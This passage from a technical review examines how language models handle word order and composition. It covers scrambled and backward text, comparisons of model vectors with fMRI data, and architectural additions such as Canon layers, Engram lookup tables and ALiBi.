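As a group, languages with freer word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were not less affected by shuffling than languages such as English and French (p = 0.55), although we might expect them to be. This may be because the shuffles go far beyond what free word order allows. All six orders of "Robot maluje kočku" ("The robot paints the cat") are good Czech, but speakers of these languages don't reorder sentences according to how many words they contain.

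Vocabulary predicted surprisal better than word-order type did. One vocabulary statistic is the share of the text made up by the 100 most common words, which is 55% in English but only 34% in Finnish. Martins and colleagues used such statistics to predict each language's surprisal curve after fitting their model to the other nine languages. The predictions explained 97% of the variation, but even a statistic with no real predictive value explained 85%, because all ten curves have a similar shape. When the researchers compared the languages separately at each value of θ, vocabulary explained an average of 79% of the variation, compared with 65% for the division into free and fixed word order.

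### Why backward text is easier for these models than for people

These experiments tested how well a model learns backward text from scratch, so their results are not directly comparable with the brain-imaging experiment in which people's language areas responded much less to backward sentences. The people in that experiment were fluent readers of normal English who were seeing backward sentences for the first time, while the models had trained only on backward text.

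The two findings are therefore compatible. Backward English seems to contain nearly as much usable structure as normal English, at least for a learner that only has to predict the next token. This fits the idea that people find backward English hard only because they learned the normal order, but it doesn't prove this explanation, since people may have limits that Transformers lack. Low surprisal also doesn't show that a model has computed the sentences' meanings.

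Giving backward sentences to a model trained only on normal text would match the human experiment more closely. Tests with scrambled sentences approximate this.

### Scrambled input for models trained on normal text

Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. They asked two models, mBERT and XLM-R, to fill in the missing word with no extra training. When they scrambled the order of all the words in each sentence, accuracy fell almost to zero in every language, and the right word was rarely among the models' top five guesses.

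Milder changes also lowered accuracy considerably. One condition scrambled the content words but left grammatical words like "the" in place, which in English moved only 16% of the words. Another swapped words with others that depended on them.

The models use word endings, but not well enough to make up for lost word order. When Feldman and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, accuracy fell in German, Spanish and Russian even without scrambling. Russian and German endings show much of a sentence's structure, but scrambling still hurt performance badly in both languages.

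These losses are far greater than those on GLUE, largely because the tasks differ. A model can often classify a review as positive from its words alone, but to fill a gap it has to identify which surrounding words belong with the missing one. Scrambling also moved the gap, so the model might predict a word that suited the gap's new neighbours and still be wrong. mBERT and XLM-R are also old and small, with 110 million and 270 million parameters, so the results may not apply to current models.

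In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to put scrambled text back in order. Scrambled sentences often have several acceptable solutions, so they used 3,543 four-character fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one correct order. They gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the correct order and an explanation of the meaning. Random guessing among the 23 orders other than the one shown would be right about 4% of the time.

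Without written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. Eleven of the twelve did better, some much better, when asked to reason first. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 20% to 62%, and GPT-4o from 23% to 38%. The size of these gains suggests that the models don't repair the expressions automatically as they read.

Kang and colleagues emphasise that models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order. That would mean a model can work out the meaning without restoring the order, as syntax-independent composition predicts. However, the expressions are fixed, so a model may recognise one from its four characters and recall its meaning without combining anything. The explanations also weren't especially accurate, with average scores between 0.40 and 0.52 out of 1, and in ten of the twelve models they were slightly worse when the model reasoned first.

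Performance also depended on the script. The models restored 25% of the expressions in simplified Chinese but only 6% in Korean, where each character represents a syllable and gives less information about meaning. This suggests that the models use the characters' meanings to restore the order, although they may also have seen the Korean expressions less often.

Kang and colleagues ran the models between October 2025 and January 2026, and several were already old or small, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they would probably do better, given the large gains from written reasoning. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can repair. The test also used four-character expressions, so we can't infer from it how those models read a sentence with two words swapped.

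## Comparing models with brains when words change places

Tests on reordered text show how well a language model handles it, but not whether the model represents sentences as people do. To study that, researchers compare a model's vectors with brain activity from people who read the same sentences. Two of these comparisons seem to conflict. In one, changing the word order of a model's input only slightly weakened its match with brain activity. In the other, Transformers matched brain activity poorly on sentences that use the same words in different roles. The studies used different methods and very different sentences, which probably explains most of the conflict.

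### Two ways to compare

The first method uses a model's vectors to predict brain activity. A scanner image consists of small cubes called voxels, and for each voxel researchers fit a formula like this:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the model's vector for a sentence, and regression chooses the weights w and the constant b. The researchers fit the formula on some of the sentences and use it to predict the responses to the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. Researchers often estimate a ceiling for the score from how well other people's responses predict one person's.

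The second method is representational similarity analysis, which Ciapparelli and colleagues used for two-word phrases. Researchers calculate how similar each pair of sentences is in the model and in the brain, then correlate the two lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three pairs have similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 in the model and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in the brain. The ranking is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. A negative result means that sentence pairs that are more similar in the model tend to be less similar in the brain.

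Regression can pick out a few useful numbers in a vector and ignore the others, but a standard similarity score counts them all. A model that stored who did what in a small part of its vector could do well under regression and badly on the similarity score.

A high score on either method shows that the model and the brain vary together across the sentences tested. It doesn't show that they combine words in the same way, because anything that affects both, such as topic or sentence length, can raise the score. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) cites studies in which even untrained Transformers predicted brain activity well.

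The match may still reflect something useful. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to match brain recordings less closely while trying to preserve their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept the match. However, this training could remove many sorts of linguistic information at once, so we can't tell from this result which sort the brain and the models share.

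### Changing what the model reads

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used the prediction method. It came from Fedorenko's laboratory, as did the imaging studies of scrambled and backward sentences. The fMRI data came from ten people who had read 627 sentences in short passages on topics such as beekeeping. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and each person read it three times.

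The researchers used GPT2-xl, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, and took its vector at the full stop that ended each sentence. They fitted the regression on 80% of the sentences in their original form, then altered the remaining 20% before giving them to the model. The people had read only normal sentences, so the experiment tests whether the model's vector for an altered sentence still predicts the brain's response to the original, not how strongly the brain responds to scrambled text.

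The table shows the score from the best layer in each condition, with the loss compared with the original sentences.

| What the model read | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 | |
| One swap of neighbouring words | 0.32 | 8% |
| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 | 17% |
| Related words separated | 0.30 | 16% |
| Backward sentence | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
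| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Grammatical words only | 0.06 | 83% |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.01 | 98% |
| Random words | 0.03 | 91% |

Even the backward sentences kept about three quarters of the original score. Nouns alone ("it beekeeper's interest plants pollen") kept more than half. The grammatical words from the same sentence ("in every to that") scored barely higher than random words. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the match between GPT-2 and the language network comes mainly from the meanings of content words, and much less from word order or grammatical words.

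Separating related words lowered the model's score no more than a few local swaps did. In the 2020 imaging study, doing so clearly reduced the response in people's language areas, while the local swaps did not. The model's score therefore doesn't depend on keeping combinable words close together, although Mollica and colleagues had proposed that the brain's response does.

Kauf and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of word order. The regression may give little weight to the parts of GPT-2's vectors that reflect syntax. Alternatively, GPT-2 may partly reconstruct the original sentence, since it can attend to every earlier word exactly as written. In the last layer, the vectors for sentences with one swap still correlated at 0.95 with those for the originals.

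There is some evidence that models can shift unusual word orders towards the standard one. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports that the middle layers of a Transformer distinguish Greek word orders, while the late layers represent the less usual orders in a form closer to the standard subject–verb–object order. But Greek allows several orders, so the model may not have been correcting errors. The study also covered only one type of sentence and doesn't show that GPT-2 does the same with scrambled English.

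### How much the score depends on the test

GPT-2 scored 0.35 for the original sentences, slightly above the estimated ceiling of 0.32 for what was predictable in the recordings. The score is misleadingly high because sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and the test data. When Kauf and colleagues kept each passage entirely in one set, the score fell to about 0.10.

One possible reason is that GPT-2's input included the earlier sentences in each passage, so its vectors for training and test sentences shared some context. The score was still about 0.26 without that context, so the researchers doubt that this is the main reason. fMRI signals also change slowly, which makes responses to consecutive sentences similar. And a regression trained without any sentences about beekeeping may predict responses to that topic poorly. The data can't separate these last two explanations.

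The overlap also weakens one comparison that is not in the table. Replacing a sentence with another from the same passage reduced the score by only 13%. But the way the researchers divided the data left about 54% of the sentences in this condition with their own vectors. A check with fewer unshuffled sentences gave the same general pattern.

The relative importance of words and word order seems more reliable than the scores themselves. Kauf and colleagues repeated the analysis with and without the earlier sentences, and with the regression trained on altered as well as original text. The pattern across conditions was similar in all four versions, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them. Without training on altered text, a score could fall just because the regression had never been fitted to vectors from scrambled sentences.

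### The same words in different roles

Most sentences in that experiment could be told apart by their words alone, so representing who did what would have helped a model little. Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences for which that information would matter. They started with six sentences and made a set of 18 related ones from each. One set is based on "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In another sentence from that set, the three nouns change places, so the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

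Both sentences are grammatical and contain the same words, but they describe different events. A model that averages word vectors gives them a similarity of 1. Other sentences in the set describe nearly the same event but add words, such as "begrudgingly" and "up from the basement", or replace a word, such as "brought" with "sold". As a result, some pairs that share fewer words are closer in meaning than pairs that share more.

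The researchers scanned 39 people and analysed the data from 30, after excluding seven who did badly on comprehension questions and two who moved too much. Participants read each sentence up to four times and answered occasional questions about its meaning. The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, including 918 controlled pairs, in which both sentences come from the same set and shared words are a poor guide to meaning.

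Fodor and colleagues compared four kinds of model with the brain:

- Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order completely.
- Transformers. The result is the average of the correlations for five models, including an OpenAI embedding model.
- A role model, for which GPT-4 labels the parts of each sentence with roles such as agent (who acts) or location. The model averages the word vectors within each role.
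- A graph model, which draws the sentence's meaning as a network of linked concepts and counts how many links two sentences share.

The role model compares agents with agents, verbs with verbs and so on. A role that appears in both sentences contributes 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of its two vectors, and a role that appears in only one contributes zero. The overall similarity is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights of 3 for the verb, 2 for each main participant, and 0.5 for each detail such as time or place. In the example, the model compares the cameraman with the director as agents, so the shared words no longer make the sentences identical.

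The researchers also asked people online to rate how similar the sentences in each pair were, and kept the ratings from 486 participants. The table shows how well each model matched the language network and these ratings. All the brain correlations control for differences in sentence length.

| Model | Brain, controlled pairs | Ratings, controlled pairs | Ratings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
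| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 | 0.564 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.683 | 0.461 |
| Graph model | 0.047 | 0.533 | 0.416 |
| Ratings by GPT-4 | | 0.838 | 0.616 |

The Transformers did much better than averaged word vectors in the brain comparison, so their vectors reflect more than a collection of words. But they did significantly worse than the role model, as the researchers had predicted. Only one Transformer, DefSent, which was trained partly on dictionary definitions, had a positive correlation, and it also turned negative when the researchers controlled for visual similarity. The negative correlations arise because these models treat sentences with exchanged roles as too similar.

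Models based only on each sentence's grammatical tree also did poorly. They could hardly distinguish the cameraman sentence from the director sentence, because swapping two nouns leaves the tree unchanged. So the role model's advantage comes from representing which word fills which role, not from sentence structure alone. This fits a view in which structure guides how the brain combines meanings. However, every sentence was grammatical, so we can't tell from this experiment whether readers need correct word order to identify the roles or could recover them from a slightly scrambled sentence.

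### Objections to the role experiment

The journal eLife published an earlier version of the study, *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), along with reviews. One reviewer objected that the comparison with the brain "is not a direct test of syntactic ability", because a Transformer might represent syntax in a way that has little effect on the overall similarity of its vectors. The reviewer suggested training a simple classifier to read syntactic information from the vectors instead.

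Fodor and colleagues replied that their claim was that the vectors have a different geometry from the brain's responses, not that Transformers lack this information. They point out that GPT-4 gave ratings very close to people's when asked directly, so it must be able to take roles into account. McCoy and colleagues' experiments support this reply, because editing a model's vector changed who was "clever" in a sentence. The brain comparison therefore shows how much roles contribute to overall similarity, not whether the model represents them.

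The role model also had an advantage, because its designers chose both how it represents sentences and how it compares them. The comparison method can make a large difference, as the graph model matched the brain much less well when the similarity between graphs was measured differently. But the role model's weights came from an earlier study, so the researchers hadn't adjusted them to fit these brain data.

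A harder problem is that people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data on the controlled pairs. The brain responses may therefore reflect something other than meaning. Unreliable ratings can't explain the low correlation, because different groups of raters agreed closely (reliability 0.954). The researchers suggest that the tasks differed too much. The raters compared two sentences side by side and were told to consider the individual words, while different people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

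This may be right, but it makes the Transformers' failure harder to interpret. Their correlation with human ratings on the controlled pairs was 0.661, almost as high as the role model's 0.683. The two differ greatly only in the brain data, where even the best correlation is small.

Part of the brain result may come from how the sentences looked. The graph model matched the visual cortex better than the language network, and long sentences produced similar brain responses regardless of their meaning. Fodor and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis while controlling for the similarity of responses in the visual cortex. The role model's correlation stayed positive, while the Transformers' correlations fell further. Appearance is thus unlikely to explain the difference between the role model and the Transformers, though another reviewer still saw a possible confound.

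*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found a similar weakness without using brain data. It compared sentence pairs that keep the roles but change the syntax with pairs that keep the syntax but change the roles. In an invented example, "The dog chased the cat" has the same roles as "The cat was chased by the dog" and the same syntax as "The cat chased the dog". People judged sentences with the same roles to be more similar, but in the last layers of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, sentences with the same syntax had more similar vectors.

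A later version, *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, acknowledges that this is a demanding test, because a model must give roles more weight than syntactic form and the particular words, but defends it on the grounds that people use language to communicate meaning. But predicting the next word also requires information about the current construction, so it may make sense for a model's vectors to give syntax more weight than people do when they judge meaning.

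### Why both results can be true

The two brain studies agree more than their titles suggest. When Fodor and colleagues used all 5,778 pairs, Transformers and averaged word vectors matched the language network almost equally well, differing by 0.001. About 84% of those pairs combine sentences from different sets, such as one about a cameraman and one about a psychologist. The words alone distinguish these sentences, so a model that ignores word order does almost as well as one that uses it. The same was true of most sentences in the GPT-2 experiment, which covered beekeeping and other topics.

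Kauf and colleagues had expected this. They wrote that structure might matter more in sentences such as "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only word order shows who introduced whom. In ordinary text, readers can often infer who did what from what is plausible. For example, they can guess who conserves what from the words "beekeeper", "conserve" and "plants" in any order.

The methods probably contribute to the difference too. A regression gives weight to roles only if that improves its predictions, and weighting them would have helped with few of the 627 sentences. Running the prediction method on the cameraman sentences would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the sentences.

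Comparisons with newer models also find that single words account for much of the match. *SCRIBE* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B nouns, verbs and adjectives with different amounts of context and used its vectors to predict the brain activity of seven people. The average correlation was 0.131 without context and 0.166 with a ten-word window. For nouns alone, a three-word window made almost no difference (0.096 compared with 0.093), while a ten-word window raised the correlation to 0.126. Nearby words therefore help, but the gain may not come from composition, because context also shows which meaning of a word such as "bank" is intended.

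According to *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), vectors from BERT's twelfth layer predicted brain activity better than its input vectors, but had no broad advantage over those from FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that some models that read in both directions scored almost as well without position encoding as with it.

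### A score for composition itself

Because word meanings dominate these comparisons, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the combining process separately in *Measuring Meaning Composition in the Human Brain with Composition Scores*. They looked at the MLP, the part of a Transformer layer that may combine what attention has brought together. The MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors, one for each of its internal units. Each stored vector, like the output, can be converted into a prediction about the next word.

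For each word in a text, the researchers measured the distance between the prediction from the whole output and the prediction from each unit. The Composition Score is

score = smallest distance / largest distance

If one unit's prediction is very close to the output, the layer may have mostly retrieved something it had stored, and the score is near 0. If no unit's prediction is close, the output must be a mixture, and the score is nearer to 1. For example, invented distances of 0.1 and 0.8 give a score of 0.125, while 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.875.

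Gao and colleagues calculated these scores for *The Little Prince* with two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then compared them with fMRI data from 49 people who had listened to the audiobook. The scores explained more of the brain activity than word frequency, the number of grammatical steps at each word, or when each word occurred. For the version tuned to follow instructions, the scores were associated with activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus and the front of the left superior temporal gyrus.

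The comparison gives the Composition Score an advantage, because its regression used 32 values for each word, one per layer, while each alternative used only one. It is also doubtful that the score measures composition. A randomly initialised Llama 2 scored about 1 in every layer, the highest possible value, although it had learned no meanings to combine. In an early layer of the trained model, text that ended in "the" tended to score high and text that ended in "of" or "by" tended to score low, which has no obvious connection to how much meaning the listener has just combined. Gao and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand these patterns. They also didn't test scrambled text, so they couldn't show whether the score changes when neighbouring words become harder to combine.

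## Transformers with built-in mixing of neighbouring tokens

Researchers can test what a model needs in order to combine neighbouring words by changing its architecture, training both versions on the same text and seeing which learns better. Comparisons with brain activity can't show this. In an ordinary Transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, and the model has to learn when to use it on neighbours. Two recent additions combine neighbouring tokens more directly. Canon layers mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, and Engram looks up a stored vector for the last two or three tokens.

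### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, named Canon layers after the musical canon, in which a melody repeats after a delay. The idea is that attention is a wasteful way to fetch information from a neighbouring position. Suppose a text mentions "Kim Lee", and the model later has to predict "Lee" after a second "Kim". The first "Kim" can't use information from the word after it, so a Transformer normally needs one attention layer to copy "Kim" to the position of "Lee" and another to find that position from the second "Kim". In a copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer model needed vectors of at least 128 numbers without a Canon layer, but 16 were enough with one.

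If hₜ is the vector at position t, the layer computes

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

where ⊙ multiplies the numbers in matching places. The model learns the four lists of weights during training and then applies the same ones at every position. Engineers call this kind of operation a short convolution.

Suppose "tasty" is (1, 2), "apple" is (3, 0), w₁ is (0.5, 0.1) and the other weights are zero. In "tasty apple", the layer adds (0.5, 0.2) to the vector at "apple", which becomes (3.5, 0.2). In "apple tasty", it adds (1.5, 0) to the vector at "tasty", which becomes (2.5, 2). So the result depends on word order.

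However, a Canon layer mixes neighbouring words in the same proportions whether or not they belong together. For example, it adds "ate" to "the" in "ate the" just as it adds "tasty" to "apple" in "tasty apple". The attention and MLP layers still have to use the helpful mixtures and ignore the others.

Engineers can insert the layer in four places:

| Position | What the layer mixes |
|---|---|
| A | The vectors that enter attention |
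| B | The queries, keys and values inside attention |
| C | The vectors that enter the MLP |
| D | The vectors inside the MLP, before its nonlinear function |

With these additions in every layer, information can spread well beyond three tokens. Short convolutions predate Allen-Zhu's recipe. Primer, a 2021 design, applied them to queries, keys and values, and several alternatives to the Transformer use them in a similar place. Allen-Zhu's recipe differs mainly in using the other three places and in adding the mixture to the original vector instead of replacing it.

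### Sixty-four training runs

Canon's benefit was hard to see at first in models trained on real text, because with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens it was generally smaller than the differences between runs with different random starting points. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. The results were public by December 2025, and the full paper followed in November 2026.

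Sixteen of the runs compare ordinary Transformers with versions that have Canon layers in all four places. The table shows the scores without and with Canon. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score.

| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Tokens saved |
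|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |

The additions increased the number of parameters by only 0.15% in the smallest model and 0.07% in the largest. An early implementation slowed each training step by about 13%, so a 30% saving in tokens would save about 20% of the training time. In a later test on a different model, a faster implementation reduced the slowdown to between 2% and 3%.

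The Canon models had the higher 13-test average in all eight pairs of runs with matching data and learning rates, and in each of the four settings the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run. A 1.8-point difference on MMLU would not be convincing by itself, because scores moved by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. The estimated saving for the largest model is fairly stable, ranging from about 25% to 34% depending on how Allen-Zhu smoothed the curves and which target score the calculation used. We don't know whether the gain became visible because there was more text or because the text was better.

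We also can't credit all of the gain to Canon layers. The Canon models applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of the numbers in each attention head, while the ordinary models applied it to all of them. Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments suggested this reduction, since Canon layers already help a model locate nearby tokens. But none of the 64 runs combines Canon layers with full rotary encoding in an ordinary Transformer, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes.

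In one test, the model had to find a person's birth year among about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1% with the Canon recipe, one of the largest improvements. Reduced rotary encoding may have contributed to this gain, because it is known to help with unfamiliar lengths and the full prompts could be slightly longer than any text the models had trained on.

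Neither change helped much when a model had to combine two facts. The test gave the birth years of three people, paired each with a new person born in the same year, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of that. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The models had only been pretrained, so the result doesn't apply to the much stronger models that companies now offer.

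### Where the gain comes from

Canon layers may help because they join word pieces at the start of the network, which ordinary models do with attention. Allen-Zhu tested this in small models trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between names and must follow a chain of links from a given name without writing down the steps. Models with Canon layers throughout the network could follow chains two to four times as long as models without them, but most of this improvement disappeared when Canon layers were used only at the start of the network.

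Learning curves are also evidence against the word-piece explanation. In some cases, Canon made no difference to how quickly a model learned to follow a single link, but helped a great deal with longer chains. If the benefit came from recognising the names, it should also have appeared with one link. In the hardest version, each pair of names was 10 to 14 tokens long, far more than the four covered by one Canon layer.

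In Allen-Zhu's explanation, a model first learns to follow one link, then two, then three. To learn each next step, it must keep information in earlier layers and at earlier tokens that the simpler task did not require. Canon layers give the training signal a short path back to those tokens, so the model can make these adjustments sooner. Allen-Zhu presents this as a gain in efficiency and expects that an ordinary Transformer could reach similar accuracy with enough training.

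In another artificial task, which is closer to phrase structure, the models learned strings of symbols generated by context-free grammars. These grammars build larger units from smaller ones, much as a sentence contains phrases within phrases. A few neighbouring symbols are not enough to identify the unit they belong to, so the model has to use the whole string. Canon layers helped, but the models still struggled with the hardest grammar. This was the only task on which models with Canon layers did clearly worse without position encoding than with it. Mixing neighbours therefore seems useful but not sufficient for learning nested structure. The symbols have no meanings, so the task tests only the structural side of composition.

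The other 48 large training runs used linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. The simplest of the three kinds lets old information fade and adds new information at each token. A more elaborate one, Gated DeltaNet, first compares new information with what the memory already holds, then stores a correction. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet led the simplest model by up to 1.1 points on the 13 tests. With them, the two were within 0.3 points at every size. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of what the more elaborate mechanisms do may be little more than mixing neighbouring tokens. If so, researchers comparing architectures can easily credit a complicated mechanism with gains that a simple sum provides.

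### Looking up the last few tokens

A Canon layer treats every pair of neighbours in the same way. Engram, by contrast, has stored vectors for particular sequences. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed it at DeepSeek and Peking University and published it in January 2026. When the model reaches the end of "the Milky Way", and each word is one token, Engram works as follows:

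1. It treats tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space as the same token.
2. It takes the last two tokens ("Milky Way") and the last three ("the Milky Way").
3. Hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers in large tables of vectors. The model reads those rows and joins them into one long vector. It learned the contents of the tables during training.
4. The model compares the retrieved vector with the running vector at "Way" to decide how much of it to use.
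5. It multiplies the retrieved information by the resulting number, mixes in a little from earlier positions with a short convolution, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The number in the fourth step is called a gate, and the formula for it is

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

In this formula, h is the running vector and k is the retrieved vector after multiplication by a learned matrix, both rescaled to a standard size. The number of entries in each vector is d, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the value in brackets is 2, the gate is about 0.88 and most of the retrieved information gets through, whereas a value of −2 gives a gate of about 0.12. The model needs a gate because unrelated sequences sometimes share a row and a phrase can mean different things in different contexts.

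Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, a Transformer whose MLPs are split into many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had fewer experts and used the freed parameters for lookup tables at two of its 30 layers.

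| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Engram improved reasoning and programming as well as knowledge, but made almost no difference on WinoGrande. That is only one test, though it fits the idea that stored sequences help less when the answer depends on the whole sentence.

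*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, found smaller benefits. Adding Engram to a model with 2.8 billion parameters raised its average over nine tests from 51.95 to 52.43. In a model with 0.92 billion parameters, the average fell from 45.62 to 45.03. A nine-point drop on a single yes-or-no reading test accounts for the whole fall, so it may not mean much. Still, Engram's advantage seems to depend on the size of the model or the amount of training.

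### What the early layers no longer have to do

According to Cheng and colleagues, Engram frees a model's early layers from reconstructing fixed local patterns, such as names and set phrases. They cite an earlier study of how a model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector at "Wales" represents the country. In the fourth and fifth it represents the title, and in the sixth it finally represents Diana. A lookup table could provide some of this information immediately, leaving more layers for other work.

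Two comparisons support this account. Early-layer predictions were closer to the final predictions in the model with Engram than in the model without it. Vectors in the fifth layer of the Engram model also resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model. But the second comparison used only the last tokens of names, which a lookup table should help with, so it doesn't show that Engram saves seven layers on unfamiliar phrases.

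The gate also opened most at the ends of familiar sequences, including "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The researchers picked the gates that showed this pattern most clearly for display, so the examples are not representative of all the gates.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This large difference suggests that the tables mainly store facts about names and phrases, while the rest of the network is mostly responsible for understanding a passage. However, removing a part that a model has learned to rely on can damage it in ways that are hard to interpret.

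### Faster learning and the meaning of phrases

Engram was designed for phrases that occur often in the training text. If "tasty apple" is rare, its rows in the lookup table will contain little useful information or mostly reflect other sequences that share them. The lookup also depends on token order, so "apple tasty" leads to different rows. A lookup table therefore can't explain how a reader understands "apple tasty", and a model with Engram would have to rely on its other parts to interpret it.

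*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that ignores word order within the phrase. It averages the starting vectors of the last few tokens and adds the average to the residual stream of an already trained model, in proportion to how similar the average and the stream are. Without further training, this raised the average score on ten tests by 1.0 to 1.7 points across six models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. "Tasty apple" and "apple tasty" have the same average, so some information about neighbouring words is useful to a model even without their order.

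Qu and colleagues also found that these averages resembled the model's own vectors. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the mean cosine similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the averages across positions and 0.01 for random tokens. But each average includes the current token, and the residual stream starts from that token's vector, so some similarity would exist even if the model never combined the token with its neighbours.

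*Memory Grafting* comes closer to storing composed meanings. Cheng, Guan and colleagues ran a larger model on millions of common sequences of two to four tokens and saved its vector at the last token of each. A smaller model looked up these vectors during training and used ordinary Engram for other sequences. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average from 52.43 with Engram alone to 53.86. This shows that the smaller model can use the results of another model's processing, but not that it has learned to combine the words itself.

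None of these gains is direct evidence about composition. A model could do better on MMLU because it recognises more names, learns facts from fewer examples or finds relevant words more easily, and still be no better at inferring that a fake apple is not an apple. The failure on two-hop questions also doesn't show that the models can't combine an adjective with a noun, since following a link between two people is a different skill.

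Researchers could test composition more directly by comparing matched Transformers, with and without Canon layers, on unfamiliar adjective–noun phrases in normal and swapped order. They could then copy a Canon layer's output from one phrase into another, as Busigin and Pinter did with attention and split words. This would not require training new models, because Allen-Zhu has released the 16 Transformers.

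### Use in other models

Developers have since used similar components in much larger models. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes a 975-billion-parameter model, released in July 2026, that applies short convolutions to its running vectors so that attention and the experts don't have to handle local information. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that Inkling uses these convolutions in every layer and also replaces rotary encoding with a learned preference based on distance.

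Allen-Zhu lists Inkling and another large open model, Marin 535B, as recent examples of models with short convolutions. Both apply them inside attention and to the outputs of attention and the MLPs, which is slightly different from the Canon arrangement. Lookup tables have also spread to more models. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses hashed token sequences with a gate, much like Engram, and that LongCat-Flash-Lite also learns vectors for tokens or short sequences.

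This shows that developers find the components worth including, but not how much they contribute, because Inkling also differs from other models in its data, size and position encoding.

### Does a preference for recent words make models more like people?

Readers don't keep an exact copy of everything they have read, whereas a Transformer's attention can reach any earlier token in its context window. Some researchers have therefore given models a recency bias, which gives recent words more weight. Canon layers also make nearby words easier to use, but they leave distant ones just as accessible to attention.

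ALiBi, the position encoding that lowers attention scores with distance, is closer to fading memory. In a layer with H attention heads, it subtracts

distance × 2^(−8h/H)

from the scores in head number h, as Allen-Zhu sets out. With eight heads, the first subtracts 0.5 for each token of distance and the last subtracts about 0.004. For a word ten tokens back, the first head's score falls by 5, which multiplies the word's weight relative to the current token by about 0.007. In the last head, the factor is 0.96. The model therefore has some heads that see almost nothing beyond the nearest words and others that hardly forget.

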